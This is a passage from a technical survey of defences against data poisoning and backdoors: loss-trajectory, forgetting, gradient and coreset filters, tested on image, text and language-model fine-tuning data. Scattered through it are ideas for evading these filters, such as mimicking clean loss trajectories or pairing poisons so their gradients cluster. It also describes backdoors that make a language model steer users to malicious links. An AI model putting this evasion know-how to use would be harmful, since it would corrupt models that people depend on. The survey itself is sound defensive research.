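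Defenses that work against one attack can fail when a dataset contains several. Activation clustering is designed for two groups in a poisoned class, but a class with two attacks may contain three. It reduced the frequency attack's success rate to 0.63% when that was the only attack in CIFAR-10, but left it at 99.79% when all seven attacks were present. With a low-loss filter, examples from one quickly learned attack can take up all the places at the bottom of the ranking, so the filter misses the other attacks.

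### The cost of removing 40%

BaDLoss lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on the traffic signs. Removing less data preserved more accuracy but left most of the attacks working, as these CIFAR-10 results show:

| Share of data removed | Clean accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.33% | 82.24% |
| 20% | 90.95% | 60.24% |
| 30% | 89.88% | 33.25% |
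| 40% | 88.43% | 11.35% |
| 50% | 85.75% | 6.39% |

The 40% row should match the 7.98% in the main results, but the random-noise attack succeeded 29.69% of the time in this row and 6.16% of the time in the main results. Alex and colleagues don't explain the difference.

A perfect ranking would put all the poison in the top 8%. Removing 10% had no effect on average attack success, so many clean images must have had higher scores than the poison. The comparison with other filters is also uneven, because spectral signatures and the low-loss filter removed only 15% of the data. When BaDLoss removed 20%, it still did worse than spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, so much of its advantage there came from discarding more data. Its score was clearly better on the traffic signs, where removing 10% reduced attack success to 48%.

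Alex and colleagues chose the 40% threshold by measuring attack success on CIFAR-10, which a defender who doesn't know the triggers can't do. They then used the same threshold everywhere. On ImageNet, only 0.28% of the images were poisoned, so over 99% of the images removed must have been clean. Average attack success there fell from 88.57% to 15.61%, and clean accuracy fell from 57.99% to 54.49%.

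Some attacks worked even after this much filtering. The clean-label attack with wavy stripes succeeded 33.52% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.36% without a defence. On Imagenette, a set of about 9,500 photographs, its success rate fell only from 56.51% to 53.18%. Alex and colleagues suspect that trajectories are noisier in small datasets.

### Telltale

BaDLoss uses the early part of training, but Gao and colleagues found that poisoned and clean trajectories are easier to separate after the network has converged. Their filter, Telltale, also needs no clean reference set:

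1. Train a network and record every example's loss. When the validation loss levels off, discard the earlier part of each trajectory and continue training for a set number of epochs.
2. Compress the remaining trajectories with an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise its input in fewer numbers.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a sequence as a sum of waves, and keep the amplitude and phase of each wave.
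4. Cluster the results with DBSCAN and remove the points it separates from the clean data.

In the first CIFAR-10 test, the network trained for 120 epochs and Telltale kept only the losses from epoch 93 onwards. Using the whole trajectory instead reduced the detection rate from 99.90% to 90.21% and raised the false positive rate from 0.17% to 2.13%.

The Fourier transform can separate the size of a fluctuation from its timing. The trajectories (0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1) are 0.8 apart, but the waves that make them up have the same amplitudes and differ only in phase. However, Telltale applies the transform after compression, so its waves may not correspond to rises and falls in the loss.

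Without the transform, detection fell to 83.30% and false positives rose to 40.10%. Removing the autoencoder had a similar effect. These steps also change the scale of the data, and DBSCAN uses a fixed neighbourhood radius. If Gao and colleagues kept the same radius in these tests, the worse results could come partly from a radius that no longer suited the data.

DBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, so it can leave a clean dataset as one cluster. With k-means set to two clusters instead, the filter flagged 50.97% of a clean dataset.

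### Telltale on sound, text and regression

Losses exist for any kind of training data, so Telltale can also work on tasks that have no classes.

| Task | Trigger | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken commands | A cough | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Recognising spoken digits | Random noise | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Judging film reviews | A misspelled word | 99.42% | 0.17% |
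| Sorting questions by type | "Do" at the start | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Estimating age from a photograph | A white square | 100% | 0.04% |

The last task was a regression problem in which the attacker labeled every poisoned photograph with an age of 50. The text results come from small networks that made 50 to 100 passes over their data, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

Gao and colleagues state that Telltale detected at least 95.52% of the poison in all their evaluations, with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%, but some of their results fall outside these bounds. Detection was lower for the spoken digits and the questions, and the false positive rate reached 1.24% on clean CIFAR-10.

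In the Narcissus test, Telltale caught 24 of the 25 poisons but also removed about 305 clean images.

### Comparison with ASSET and confusion training

Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with two methods that use trusted clean data. Each cell shows the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

| CIFAR-10 test | ASSET | Confusion training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 90.72% / 1.46% | 12.00% / 8.31% | 95.52% / 0.61% |
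| Trigger for one source class | 73.38% / 37.52% | 96.80% / 2.35% | 97.55% / 0.45% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 65.34% / 24.61% | 93.45% / 4.90% | 95.33% / 1.97% |
| No poison | – / 37.02% | – / 6.59% | – / 1.24% |

ASSET's last result may be its worst, since the method would discard over a third of a clean dataset. Confusion training did nearly as well as Telltale except against Narcissus. *RPP* (2026) reports a similar gap between ASSET and confusion training on Narcissus, with detection rates of 92.1% and 22.1%.

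These figures can't be compared directly with BaDLoss's, which measure how often attacks succeed after retraining. Dey and Islam (2026) show in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* that a filter can rank poison better than another filter and still do worse on that measure. In one of their tests, a backdoor attack that changes only labels succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining with the filter that ranked the poison better.

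### Imitating clean trajectories

An attacker who expects either filter would try to make the network learn poison at the same speed as clean data. Alex and colleagues did not run such an attack, but they propose optimising the trigger while repeatedly training a network to check the resulting trajectories. They think this would take too much computation to be practical.

An attack that needs less compute may exist. If random-noise poison goes from being learned slowly to being learned quickly as its share of the data grows, some intermediate share should give it a nearly normal average trajectory. An attacker could search for that share with a few training runs on similar data. But individual poisoned examples might still stand out. In the test with seven attacks, BaDLoss removed enough of the patch poison to stop that attack, even though the poison's average trajectory was fairly close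 to the clean ones.

Telltale's only test against an adaptive attack used Adaptive-Blend, which Qi and colleagues designed to hide poison in a network's features. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Telltale found about 143 of the 150 poisoned examples. But Adaptive-Blend is not designed to imitate the losses of clean examples after convergence, so the test does not show how well Telltale would work against an attack that is.

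### Storage and computing time

Loss trajectories take up little space. For 1.2 million ImageNet images and 15 epochs, BaDLoss stores 18 million numbers, or 72 megabytes. Five billion images would need about 300 gigabytes at the same precision, which is much less than the images take up.

Computing time is the larger drawback. On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss trains for 30 epochs and runs every image through the network again after each one to record its loss. Alex and colleagues estimate that each extra pass takes about a third as much computation as a training epoch, so the detection stage is equivalent to roughly 40 epochs. The final 100 epochs use only 60% of the data, which makes them equivalent to about 60 full ones. The total is therefore close to that of a single 100-epoch training run on the whole dataset.

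Telltale has to train a network past convergence before it can filter anything. This took 400 epochs for Narcissus, but a data seller would need to do it only once.

Both methods need repeated loss measurements for each example. Training a large language model may use most documents only once, which gives each of them a single loss instead of a trajectory. The defender could save copies of the model during training and measure the losses with each copy, but each copy would require another pass over the whole dataset.

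## Forgetting events and dataset cartography

A defender can also reduce an example's training history to one or two numbers. One way is to count forgetting events, which are the times the network gets an example wrong after getting it right. Another is dataset cartography, where the defender computes the average and variation, over the epochs, of the probability that the network gives to the example's label. Researchers developed both measures to study ordinary data, not poisoned data.

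### Calculating the measures

A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies an example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. For example, the record "wrong, right, right, wrong, right" contains one forgetting event. The first "wrong" doesn't count, because the network had not yet learned the example.

The number of forgetting events can't exceed half the number of checks, so a run with three checks allows at most one. An example that the network never gets right also has zero events, which would group it with the easiest examples. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* by ranking such examples as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often.

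For cartography, let pₑ be the probability that the network gives to the example's label after epoch e. Over E epochs, the two coordinates are

μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ and σ = √((1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²).

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) plots each training example by the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities the model assigns to its label across epochs. It calls the mean "confidence" and the standard deviation "variability". An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 over three epochs has a confidence of 0.57 and a variability of 0.29. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low values of both are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. For a poisoned example, confidence is the mean probability of the attacker's label, since that is the label in the dataset.

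### Findings on ordinary data

Toneva and colleagues wanted to know which training examples a network could do without. On CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the images had no forgetting events in any of five training runs. A network trained without the least-forgotten 30% of the images did about as well on test images as one trained on the full training set. The number of forgetting events per image was fairly stable, with an average correlation of 89% between runs.

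They then gave 20% of the images random labels. The mislabelled images were among the most forgotten, and every one was either forgotten at least once or never learned.

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped text datasets to find examples that improve a model's performance on unfamiliar data, and also used the maps to look for label errors. After they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, the flipped examples moved to lower confidence. A simple classifier separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly using confidence alone, but had an F1 score of only 70% using variability alone. The test was easy because they flipped only examples that had originally been easy for the model.

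They then applied the same method to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, and flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples as likely errors. Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the labels and judged 76% of the flagged examples in it to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

### Where poison appears

These results suggest that a poisoned example's position depends on whether it has a pattern the network can learn. The network should rarely forget an example with a strong trigger, but if a wrong label has no pattern behind it, the network learns it late and may then forget it. The invented examples below have two possible labels, so a probability above 0.5 counts as correct.

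| Example | Probability of its label, epochs 1–5 | Forgetting events | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Strong trigger | 0.80, 0.99, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Wrong label, no pattern | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.30, 0.70 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Difficult clean | 0.20, 0.30, 0.60, 0.40, 0.80 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

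Each kind of poison has a clean example close to it, and the forgetting counts alone can't separate them.

Measurements on real backdoors show the same overlap. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that about 62% of the poisons in one test had no forgetting events. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that adding more poisons increased the number with no forgetting events but barely changed the number with several. The 2022 paper attributes this to the trigger being very easy to learn.

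Suppose a defender removed every example with no forgetting events from a CIFAR-10 training set containing 500 poisons. If 62% of these poisons had no forgetting events, as in the earlier figure, and 31.3% of the clean images also had none, the filter would remove 310 poisons and about 15,500 clean images. Toneva and colleagues' results suggest that losing those clean images might reduce accuracy only slightly, but 190 poisons would remain.

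The poisons that survive filtering may also be the most harmful. Both papers found that the poisons a network forgets more often contribute more to the backdoor. An attacker who selects poisons with high forgetting counts can use fewer of them, and a filter that looks for examples without forgetting events will tend to miss them.

Forgetting counts may be of little use when developers only fine-tune a model. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that the counts had "almost no resolution" on a pretrained code model, meaning that they barely distinguished one poisoned example from another. The paper studies attacks, but a filter based on the same counts would face the same problem. Short training may be part of the reason, since it gives the model few chances to forget. The model's probabilities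 are more informative here because they can differ between examples that it always gets right.

### SEEP

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, use probabilities to find a small sample of poisoned text, then use the model's features to find the rest. The name is short for "seed and propagation". Their filter works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the untrusted data for three epochs. Score each example by the average of 1/(1 − pₑ), and take the highest-scoring 1% as seeds.
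2. For each suspected example, add its five nearest neighbours in the model's last hidden layer to the suspects.
3. Repeat step 2 until the newly added examples lie, on average, in a region where the seeds are sparse. Then remove all the suspects and retrain.

The score in step 1 magnifies small differences between probabilities close to 1. A probability of 0.99 contributes 100, and 0.999 contributes 1,000. A poisoned example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.999 therefore scores 367, while a clean example with 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99 scores 70. The ordinary mean would rank the clean example higher, at 0.96 compared with 0.83 for the poisoned one.

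When He and colleagues chose seeds by the ordinary mean, the seeds included some clean examples, and adding their neighbours brought in more. Against one attack on QNLI, a dataset of question-and-sentence pairs, the filter then removed 88% of the clean data, compared with 0.5% when they used the new score.

They tested four backdoor attacks, each at a 20% poisoning rate. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a learned pattern of synonym substitutions. The table shows averages over the four attacks. Its last column gives the attack success rate on a model trained on clean data, which makes some of the same errors without a backdoor.

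| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, SEEP | Attack success, clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 97.6% | 3.0% | 98.4% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 98.3% | 5.9% | 98.5% | 50.4% | 43.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 99.7% | 13.4% | 99.7% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| QNLI | 99.5% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

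Most of the 50.4% on OLID comes from ordinary errors. Average clean accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points on any dataset. On unpoisoned data, SEEP lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points, although it always treats 1% of the examples as seeds.

Synonym substitution was the hardest attack to remove. On AG News, SEEP missed only 0.62% of its poisoned examples (about 134 of 21,600), but the attack still succeeded 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% against a model trained on clean data.

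This attack also shows why the second stage is necessary. When He and colleagues removed the same number of SST-2 examples using only the probability score, synonym substitution succeeded 95.6% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the full method. The model apparently needs longer to learn this trigger, so many of the poisoned examples do not have extreme probabilities. They are still close together in the model's feature space, so the neighbour search can find them.

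At a 1% poisoning rate, SEEP reduced the same attack's success rate from 83.9% to 26.3% on SST-2 and from 95.1% to 29.6% on QNLI. He and colleagues did not test lower rates. With 0.1% poison, at least nine in ten seeds would be clean, and the search would probably spread through clean data. He and colleagues tuned the number of neighbours and the stopping threshold on one of the SST-2 attacks, so the results for that attack are slightly biased in SEEP's favour.

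### Keeping the examples the network is unsure about

A defender can look for a coreset instead of looking for the poison. A coreset is a subset of the data on which a model can be trained to do about as well as one trained on the full dataset. Methods for choosing coresets usually favour examples on which the network's predictions are uncertain, so they should exclude poison with a strong trigger. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) tested whether this works as a defence.

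They first compared existing scores on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison from the Blend attack. The scores included forgetting counts, gradient size, and EL2N, which measures the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the label, accumulated over epochs. All three produced subsets that preserved clean accuracy, but only EL2N kept the attack success rate low, at 2–6%. EL2N failed against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps images. Scores from a single epoch were less reliable, especially late in training, when the network is certain about most clean images too.

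Their own score accumulates entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. With two classes, an even split gives 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The method rescales the entropies to lie between 0 and 1 in each epoch, averages them over the epochs and keeps the examples with the highest averages. Unlike confidence, entropy does not depend on the example's label.

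The full method trains for ten epochs to decide how many examples to keep, then scores them over 40 more. In each of those 40 epochs, it also trains the network to be less certain about examples with above-average entropy. For CIFAR-10, the target probabilities for such an example are 0.19 for its label and 0.09 for each of the other nine classes. This widens the gap between uncertain clean images and poison. The defender then trains a new network on the selected images.

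Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the new method had an average attack success rate of 1.84% and a clean accuracy of 94.38%, compared with 94.41% without a defence. HARVEY, their earlier method, averaged a 15.32% attack success rate in the same tests. Adaptive-Blend succeeded 75.42% of the time against HARVEY, compared with 5.71% against the new method. The whole process took slightly less time than ordinary training on the full dataset.

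The coreset method typically discards over 40% of the clean images, which is a very high false positive rate for a filter, but it loses almost no accuracy. BaDLoss lost 3.3 points when it removed 40% of CIFAR-10. The networks and attacks differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that BaDLoss tends to discard unusual clean images, while the coreset method mostly discards redundant ones.

The coreset for Adaptive-Blend still contained about 150 of the 2,500 poisons. Qi and colleagues' version of the attack usually succeeded with that many mislabelled poisons, so the ones remaining here may have been unusually weak. If so, the poisons that pass this selection are not always the most harmful, although the research on forgetting counts might suggest they are.

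Zhao and Wressnegger also tested attackers who know the method. When the attacker poisoned the images that a network classifies with the least certainty, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 11.69% of the time. Giving some of the poisoned images random labels made the poison harder to separate but weakened the backdoor. With random labels on half the poisoned images, an attack that gives each image its own trigger succeeded 71% of the time without the defence and 30% with it. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the lowest they tested, the method still kept attack success below 5%.

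On text, the method's results were similar to those published for SEEP. With rare-word triggers on SST-2, attack success was 4.9%, compared with 7.4% for SEEP. With sentence-structure triggers, it was 12.7%, compared with 10.0%.

### Rare and difficult clean examples

A filter that removes frequently forgotten or low-confidence examples will also remove unusual clean ones. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes that networks tend to memorise rare examples, and that they easily forget what they have memorised. In CIFAR-10, the clean images with the most forgetting events included oddly coloured or ambiguous pictures. When Toneva and colleagues added heavy pixel noise to some images, their forgetting counts resembled those of mislabelled images, so a high count isn't enough to tell whether the label or the picture is at fault.

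These examples can be valuable. Removing 5,000 frequently forgotten images usually harmed test accuracy more than removing 5,000 rarely forgotten ones. The pattern reversed only among the most forgotten images, some of which appeared to make the network worse. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande. It reached 87.6% accuracy on a different set of puzzles, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on the full dataset.

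Discarding easy examples does less harm, but a model still needs some of them. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones was enough for the model to learn.

Coreset selection usually keeps difficult clean examples. On German traffic signs, where some classes are much rarer than others, Zhao and Wressnegger found that it gave similar or higher accuracy on the two hardest classes than training on the full clean dataset. But the same preference for difficult examples can also keep poison that has no trigger. In Toneva and colleagues' test with random labels, removing only the images with no forgetting events would have left every mislabelled image in the dataset.

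## Gradient size and gradient isolation

The probability that a network gives to an example's label also determines how strongly the example pushes on the network's parameters. This push is called the per-example gradient. A defender can measure its size or its distance from the gradients of other examples in the same class.

### The gradient of the last layer

The last layer of a classifier multiplies the features h by a matrix of weights to get one score per class, then converts the scores to probabilities p. Let e be the label written as a list, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Under the usual loss, −ln of the label's probability, raising the score of class c changes the loss at the rate p_c − e_c. Each weight multiplies one feature, so its derivative is that rate times the feature. The whole gradient is therefore (p − e)hᵀ, and its size is

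‖p − e‖ · ‖h‖.

The table shows what this gives with two classes and features of length 10.

| Probability of the label | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 12.7 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 14.0 |

In a two-class problem, an untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.5, so all the gradients start out similar in size. Once the network has learned the classes, it might give a typical clean example's label a probability of 0.9 and a mislabelled example's label 0.1, which makes the mislabelled example's gradient nine times as large. If the poisoned examples contain a trigger, the network soon learns that too, so the probability of the attacker's label approaches 1 and their gradients almost vanish.

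Gradient size and loss often rank examples similarly, but not always. Suppose a network with ten classes gives two examples' labels a probability of 0.1 each, so their losses are equal. If it puts the other 0.9 on one other class, the first factor, ‖p − e‖, is 1.27. If it spreads the 0.9 evenly over the other nine classes, the factor is 0.95. Gradient size is therefore larger when the network confidently predicts a different class than when it is unsure. It also grows with the length of the feature vector, which the loss does not measure.

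The extra factor matters most for extreme inputs. In the earlier regression example, loss filtering failed because the poison at (20, 0) pulled the line toward itself, which left it with a residual of only 2.79. When the loss is half the squared residual, the size of the gradient is the residual times x, so the poison's gradient is 56. The clean points have gradients of 1.9, 7.4, 16.7 and 29.8. Removing the point with the largest gradient and refitting would therefore give exactly the right line.

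A single poison must have a large gradient, because the gradients add up to zero at the best fit and it has to cancel those of all four clean points by itself. Several poisons can split this total. With three copies of the poison, each has a gradient of 19.5, while the clean point at (4, 8) has one of 31.2, so a filter that removes the largest gradient would discard the clean point. Gradient length was also one of the scores that did worse than SEVER on spam.

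### What clipping and noise can do

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured gradients on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020). They overlaid coats on 100 pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress" and added these pictures to 10,800 clean ones. The poisoned pictures had larger gradients than the clean ones on average, and the two sets of gradients pointed in partly opposite directions. The difference in size was greater when a network had already learned the clean pictures, because the clean gradients had shrunk by then.

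The results were different for a backdoor attack that put a white square on 1% of the pictures and labelled them "coat". The poisoned pictures had much larger gradients than the clean ones in the early epochs, but by the end of training the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient size had fallen close to zero. A defender who measured gradient size only at the end would have missed the poison.

Hong and colleagues concluded that a defence should limit every gradient instead of looking for poison, an approach they call gradient shaping. They tested it with DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect privacy. It replaces each per-example gradient g with

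g · min(1, C/‖g‖),

which shortens any gradient longer than C, and then adds random noise. With C = 2, the mislabelled example above goes from 12.7 to 2, while the typical clean one stays at 1.4.

Unlike removing points, clipping gradients doesn't require the defender to decide which points are poisoned, and it lets an unusual clean example keep some influence. However, a clipped poison also keeps some influence, because it can contribute a gradient of size up to C every time the network trains on it. If C is 2, ten poisons whose gradients point the same way can still contribute a combined gradient of size 20.

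The results depended heavily on the attack:

- **Random label flips.** With poison equal to 40% of the clean data, a linear classifier lost 2.8% of its accuracy in normal training and 1.1% with clipping.
- **Steinhardt and colleagues' attack.** The same amount of poison cost the classifier 17.8% of its accuracy. Clipping did not help, and a strict limit raised the loss to 21.7%. Adding noise did not help either.
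- **One clean-label poison aimed at one input.** On a dataset of shopping records, clipping reduced the attack success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%, at a cost of less than 10% of the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping and noise together reduced it from 50% to 21%, at a cost of 15%.
- **Several such poisons.** On the shopping records, clipping alone left the attack success rate above 94%, though the attacker needed about five poisons instead of one. Enough noise to bring the rate down to 7% cost a linear model three-quarters of its accuracy.

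Hong and colleagues call the attack by Steinhardt and colleagues unrealistic because its 4,320 poisons sit at only three distinct points. This criticism seems too generous to the defence, because an attacker can add a little noise to make the copies distinct, as Koh and colleagues noted.

Clipping and noise also gave some lasting protection. When the researchers trained a model with them and later retrained it normally with one poison in the data, the attack succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a model never trained with clipping and noise.

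### Why effective poisons become isolated

Yang and colleagues went back to removing points, but they compared gradients with one another instead of measuring their size. Their filter, EPIC, is aimed mainly at targeted clean-label attacks. In one of these, gradient matching, the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images so that their gradients resemble the gradient of a chosen test image with a false label. The attacker wants the network to behave as if it had trained on that mislabelled image.

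Most of these alterations fail. In one set of 500 gradient-matching poisons, the smallest subset Yang and colleagues found that made the attack work when the network trained from scratch contained only 8% of the poisons. The attacker may change each pixel only slightly, and for most images this isn't enough to match such a high-dimensional gradient. When the defender retrains only the last layer of an existing network, the gradient has far fewer dimensions to match. In a similar test of another attack, Bullseye Polytope, about 90% of the poisons were effective in this setting.

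The failed poisons keep gradients similar to those of their own class. The gradients of effective poisons move away from those of their class and toward the target's gradient as training proceeds. Each effective poison starts from a different image and its gradient follows a different path, so for much of training its gradient resembles neither those of its class nor those of the other effective poisons.

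EPIC looks for such isolated gradients:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. Within each class, choose a set of medoids, which are real examples picked so that every example's gradient is close to that of some medoid. The medoids make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.
3. Assign each example to its nearest medoid.
4. Remove every medoid that has no example other than itself.
5. Train for a few more epochs and return to step 2.

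To save time, the filter uses only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer.

Suppose the gradients in a class were single numbers, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0, 3.1 and 7.0, and the defender chose three medoids. The best choice is 1.1, either 3.0 or 3.1, and 7.0. The example at 7.0 is alone in its cluster, so the filter removes it. If the attacker adds another poison at 7.1, the two share a medoid and the filter keeps both.

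### Attack success, accuracy and time

The main test used 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each with 500 gradient-matching poisons aimed at one test image. Attack success is the share of versions in which the network misclassified that image as intended. These are the results after 200 epochs:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% | 1 h 18 min |
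| DP-SGD | 2% | 80.7% | 1 h 23 min |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.7% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1 h 28 min |

EPIC took about 40% longer than ordinary training in the first setting, although Yang and colleagues write that it needs nearly no extra time. It was still much faster than its closest rival, adversarial poisoning, which trains the network on poisons that the defender creates. In a shorter test of 40 epochs, adversarial poisoning took about two hours and EPIC took 22 minutes, with similar accuracy.

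EPIC worked even better when the defender retrained only the last layer. It cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor that also matches gradients, was the hardest attack to stop. EPIC cut its success rate from 78.5% to 11.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%.

Yang and colleagues prove that training with EPIC reduces the loss about as well as training on all the data if the removed points contribute little to the total gradient. The theorem does not guarantee that the filter finds the poisoned points.

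They did not test an adaptive attack. They expect that making poisons share a gradient path would take too much computation and might weaken them, but they leave open whether an attacker could choose starting images that produce clustered gradients. As the numerical example shows, pairing each poison with another that has a similar gradient might be enough.

### Later tests of EPIC

The same three researchers tested EPIC again in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), which proposes adding noise to every image instead of removing any. Against stronger gradient-matching poisons, both methods reduced attack success from 75% to zero in 20 trials, with a clean accuracy of 90.0% for EPIC and 91.5% for the new method. Against Sleeper Agent, EPIC left a success rate of 23.9% with 10% medoids and 9.1% with 20%, but using 20% reduced clean accuracy to 86.2%.

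Other groups found larger drops in accuracy. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) tested EPIC on a network whose last layer was retrained on only 500 images, 14% of them poisoned. None of the three attacks succeeded, but clean accuracy fell from 89% to 70–74% with 10% or 20% medoids, and to 16–33% with 30%. The paper attributes the difference from the original results to the retraining data. Yang and colleagues had retrained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which the network had already seen. With only 50 images per class, repeated removal probably leaves too little to learn from.

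Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, report much weaker protection. In their test of Bullseye Polytope, where the defender retrains the whole network, EPIC reduced attack success only from 46% to 42%, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported a fall from 80% to zero. But this is weak evidence against EPIC, because Branch and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, they don't give their settings for EPIC, and their reference for EPIC leads to an unrelated paper.

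The objection about rare groups is better supported. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran EPIC on photographs of birds, in which few of the water birds appeared against land. The filter removed these pictures at about the same rate as the poison. EPIC also caused the drop from 55% to 41% mentioned earlier, in a test on faces. In three tests on birds, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 3 to 7 points lower than when the researchers prevented EPIC from removing rare examples. Overall accuracy stayed at about 94% or 95%, so a defender who checked only that figure would not have noticed the loss. Sparing the rare examples hardly changed attack success, but it required knowing which examples were rare.

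### Gradients in fine-tuning data

Many backdoors in language models teach one fixed response, so their poisons tend to have similar gradients instead of isolated ones. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces GraCeFul, a filter that removes a cluster of examples. GraCeFul computes each example's gradient for the model's output layer before any fine-tuning. A cosine transform, similar to the one used in image compression, and a further compression step reduce this huge matrix to 32 numbers. GraCeFul then divides the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one, assuming that most of the data is clean.

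Wu and colleagues tested it on question-and-answer data with two 7-billion-parameter models. They report nearly perfect detection and an average attack success rate of zero.

*GradSentry* tests both GraCeFul and its own filter, which scores each example's gradient by the entropy of its singular values. Two of GraCeFul's designers also worked on *GradSentry*. When 10% of the data was poisoned, GraCeFul caught 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples on three datasets and about 89% on the fourth, WebQA, where it removed almost no clean examples. But when WebQA contained no poison, GraCeFul discarded 48% of the dataset, because it always splits the data into two clusters. It also did badly when more than half the data was poisoned and the smaller cluster was the clean one.

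GradSentry discarded 11% of clean WebQA and less than 1% of each of the other three datasets. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a model with 7 billion parameters, or roughly 6 to 14 hours for a million examples. When it used gradients from a middle layer instead of the output layer, its automatic threshold marked nearly every example as poison.

The formula for the last layer suggests what GradSentry may be measuring. A language model predicts one token at a time, so an example's output-layer gradient is a sum,

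Σ (p_t − e_t)h_tᵀ,

with one term for each token t that counts toward the loss. A single term has only one non-zero singular value, which gives an entropy of zero. More tokens can add more directions and raise the entropy. Every poison in these tests had the same sentence added to its answer, telling the user to click a malicious link. If only the answer counts toward the loss, as is common in fine-tuning, poisoned examples could score higher partly because their answers are longer.

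The repeated sentence may also explain why the poisons form a clear cluster in GraCeFul, since the same target tokens produce similar gradients. A simple search for repeated sentences might have found the poisons too. Neither filter has been shown to detect a backdoor whose responses are short and varied.

The adaptive attack in *GradSentry* does not settle this. The attacker knew the filter and tried to make the poisoned gradients look like those of complex clean examples, but GradSentry still caught all the poison. However, the attacker kept the same added sentence, which may have made the poison detectable.

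## Why correctly labelled poisons can look normal

A wrong label often reveals a poisoned example. It can place a picture of an aeroplane among images labelled as birds, raise the example's loss, or make its gradient point in a different direction from the gradients of the rest of its class. A clean-label poison has a correct label, but its small alteration must still change what the model learns. The traces it leaves depend on how the alteration causes that change.

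### How a small alteration changes a model

An attacker can alter a training example until its features match those of a chosen target, a test input they want the model to misclassify. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) called this feature collision in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish, and the attacker gives a photograph of a dog the same features. Training moves the decision boundary to put the altered photograph on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too.

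They tested this by retraining only the last layer of an existing network on 1,801 pictures of dogs and fish, one of them poisoned. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and lowered accuracy on other test pictures by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The conditions favoured the attacker because the layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, enough to fit every training picture.

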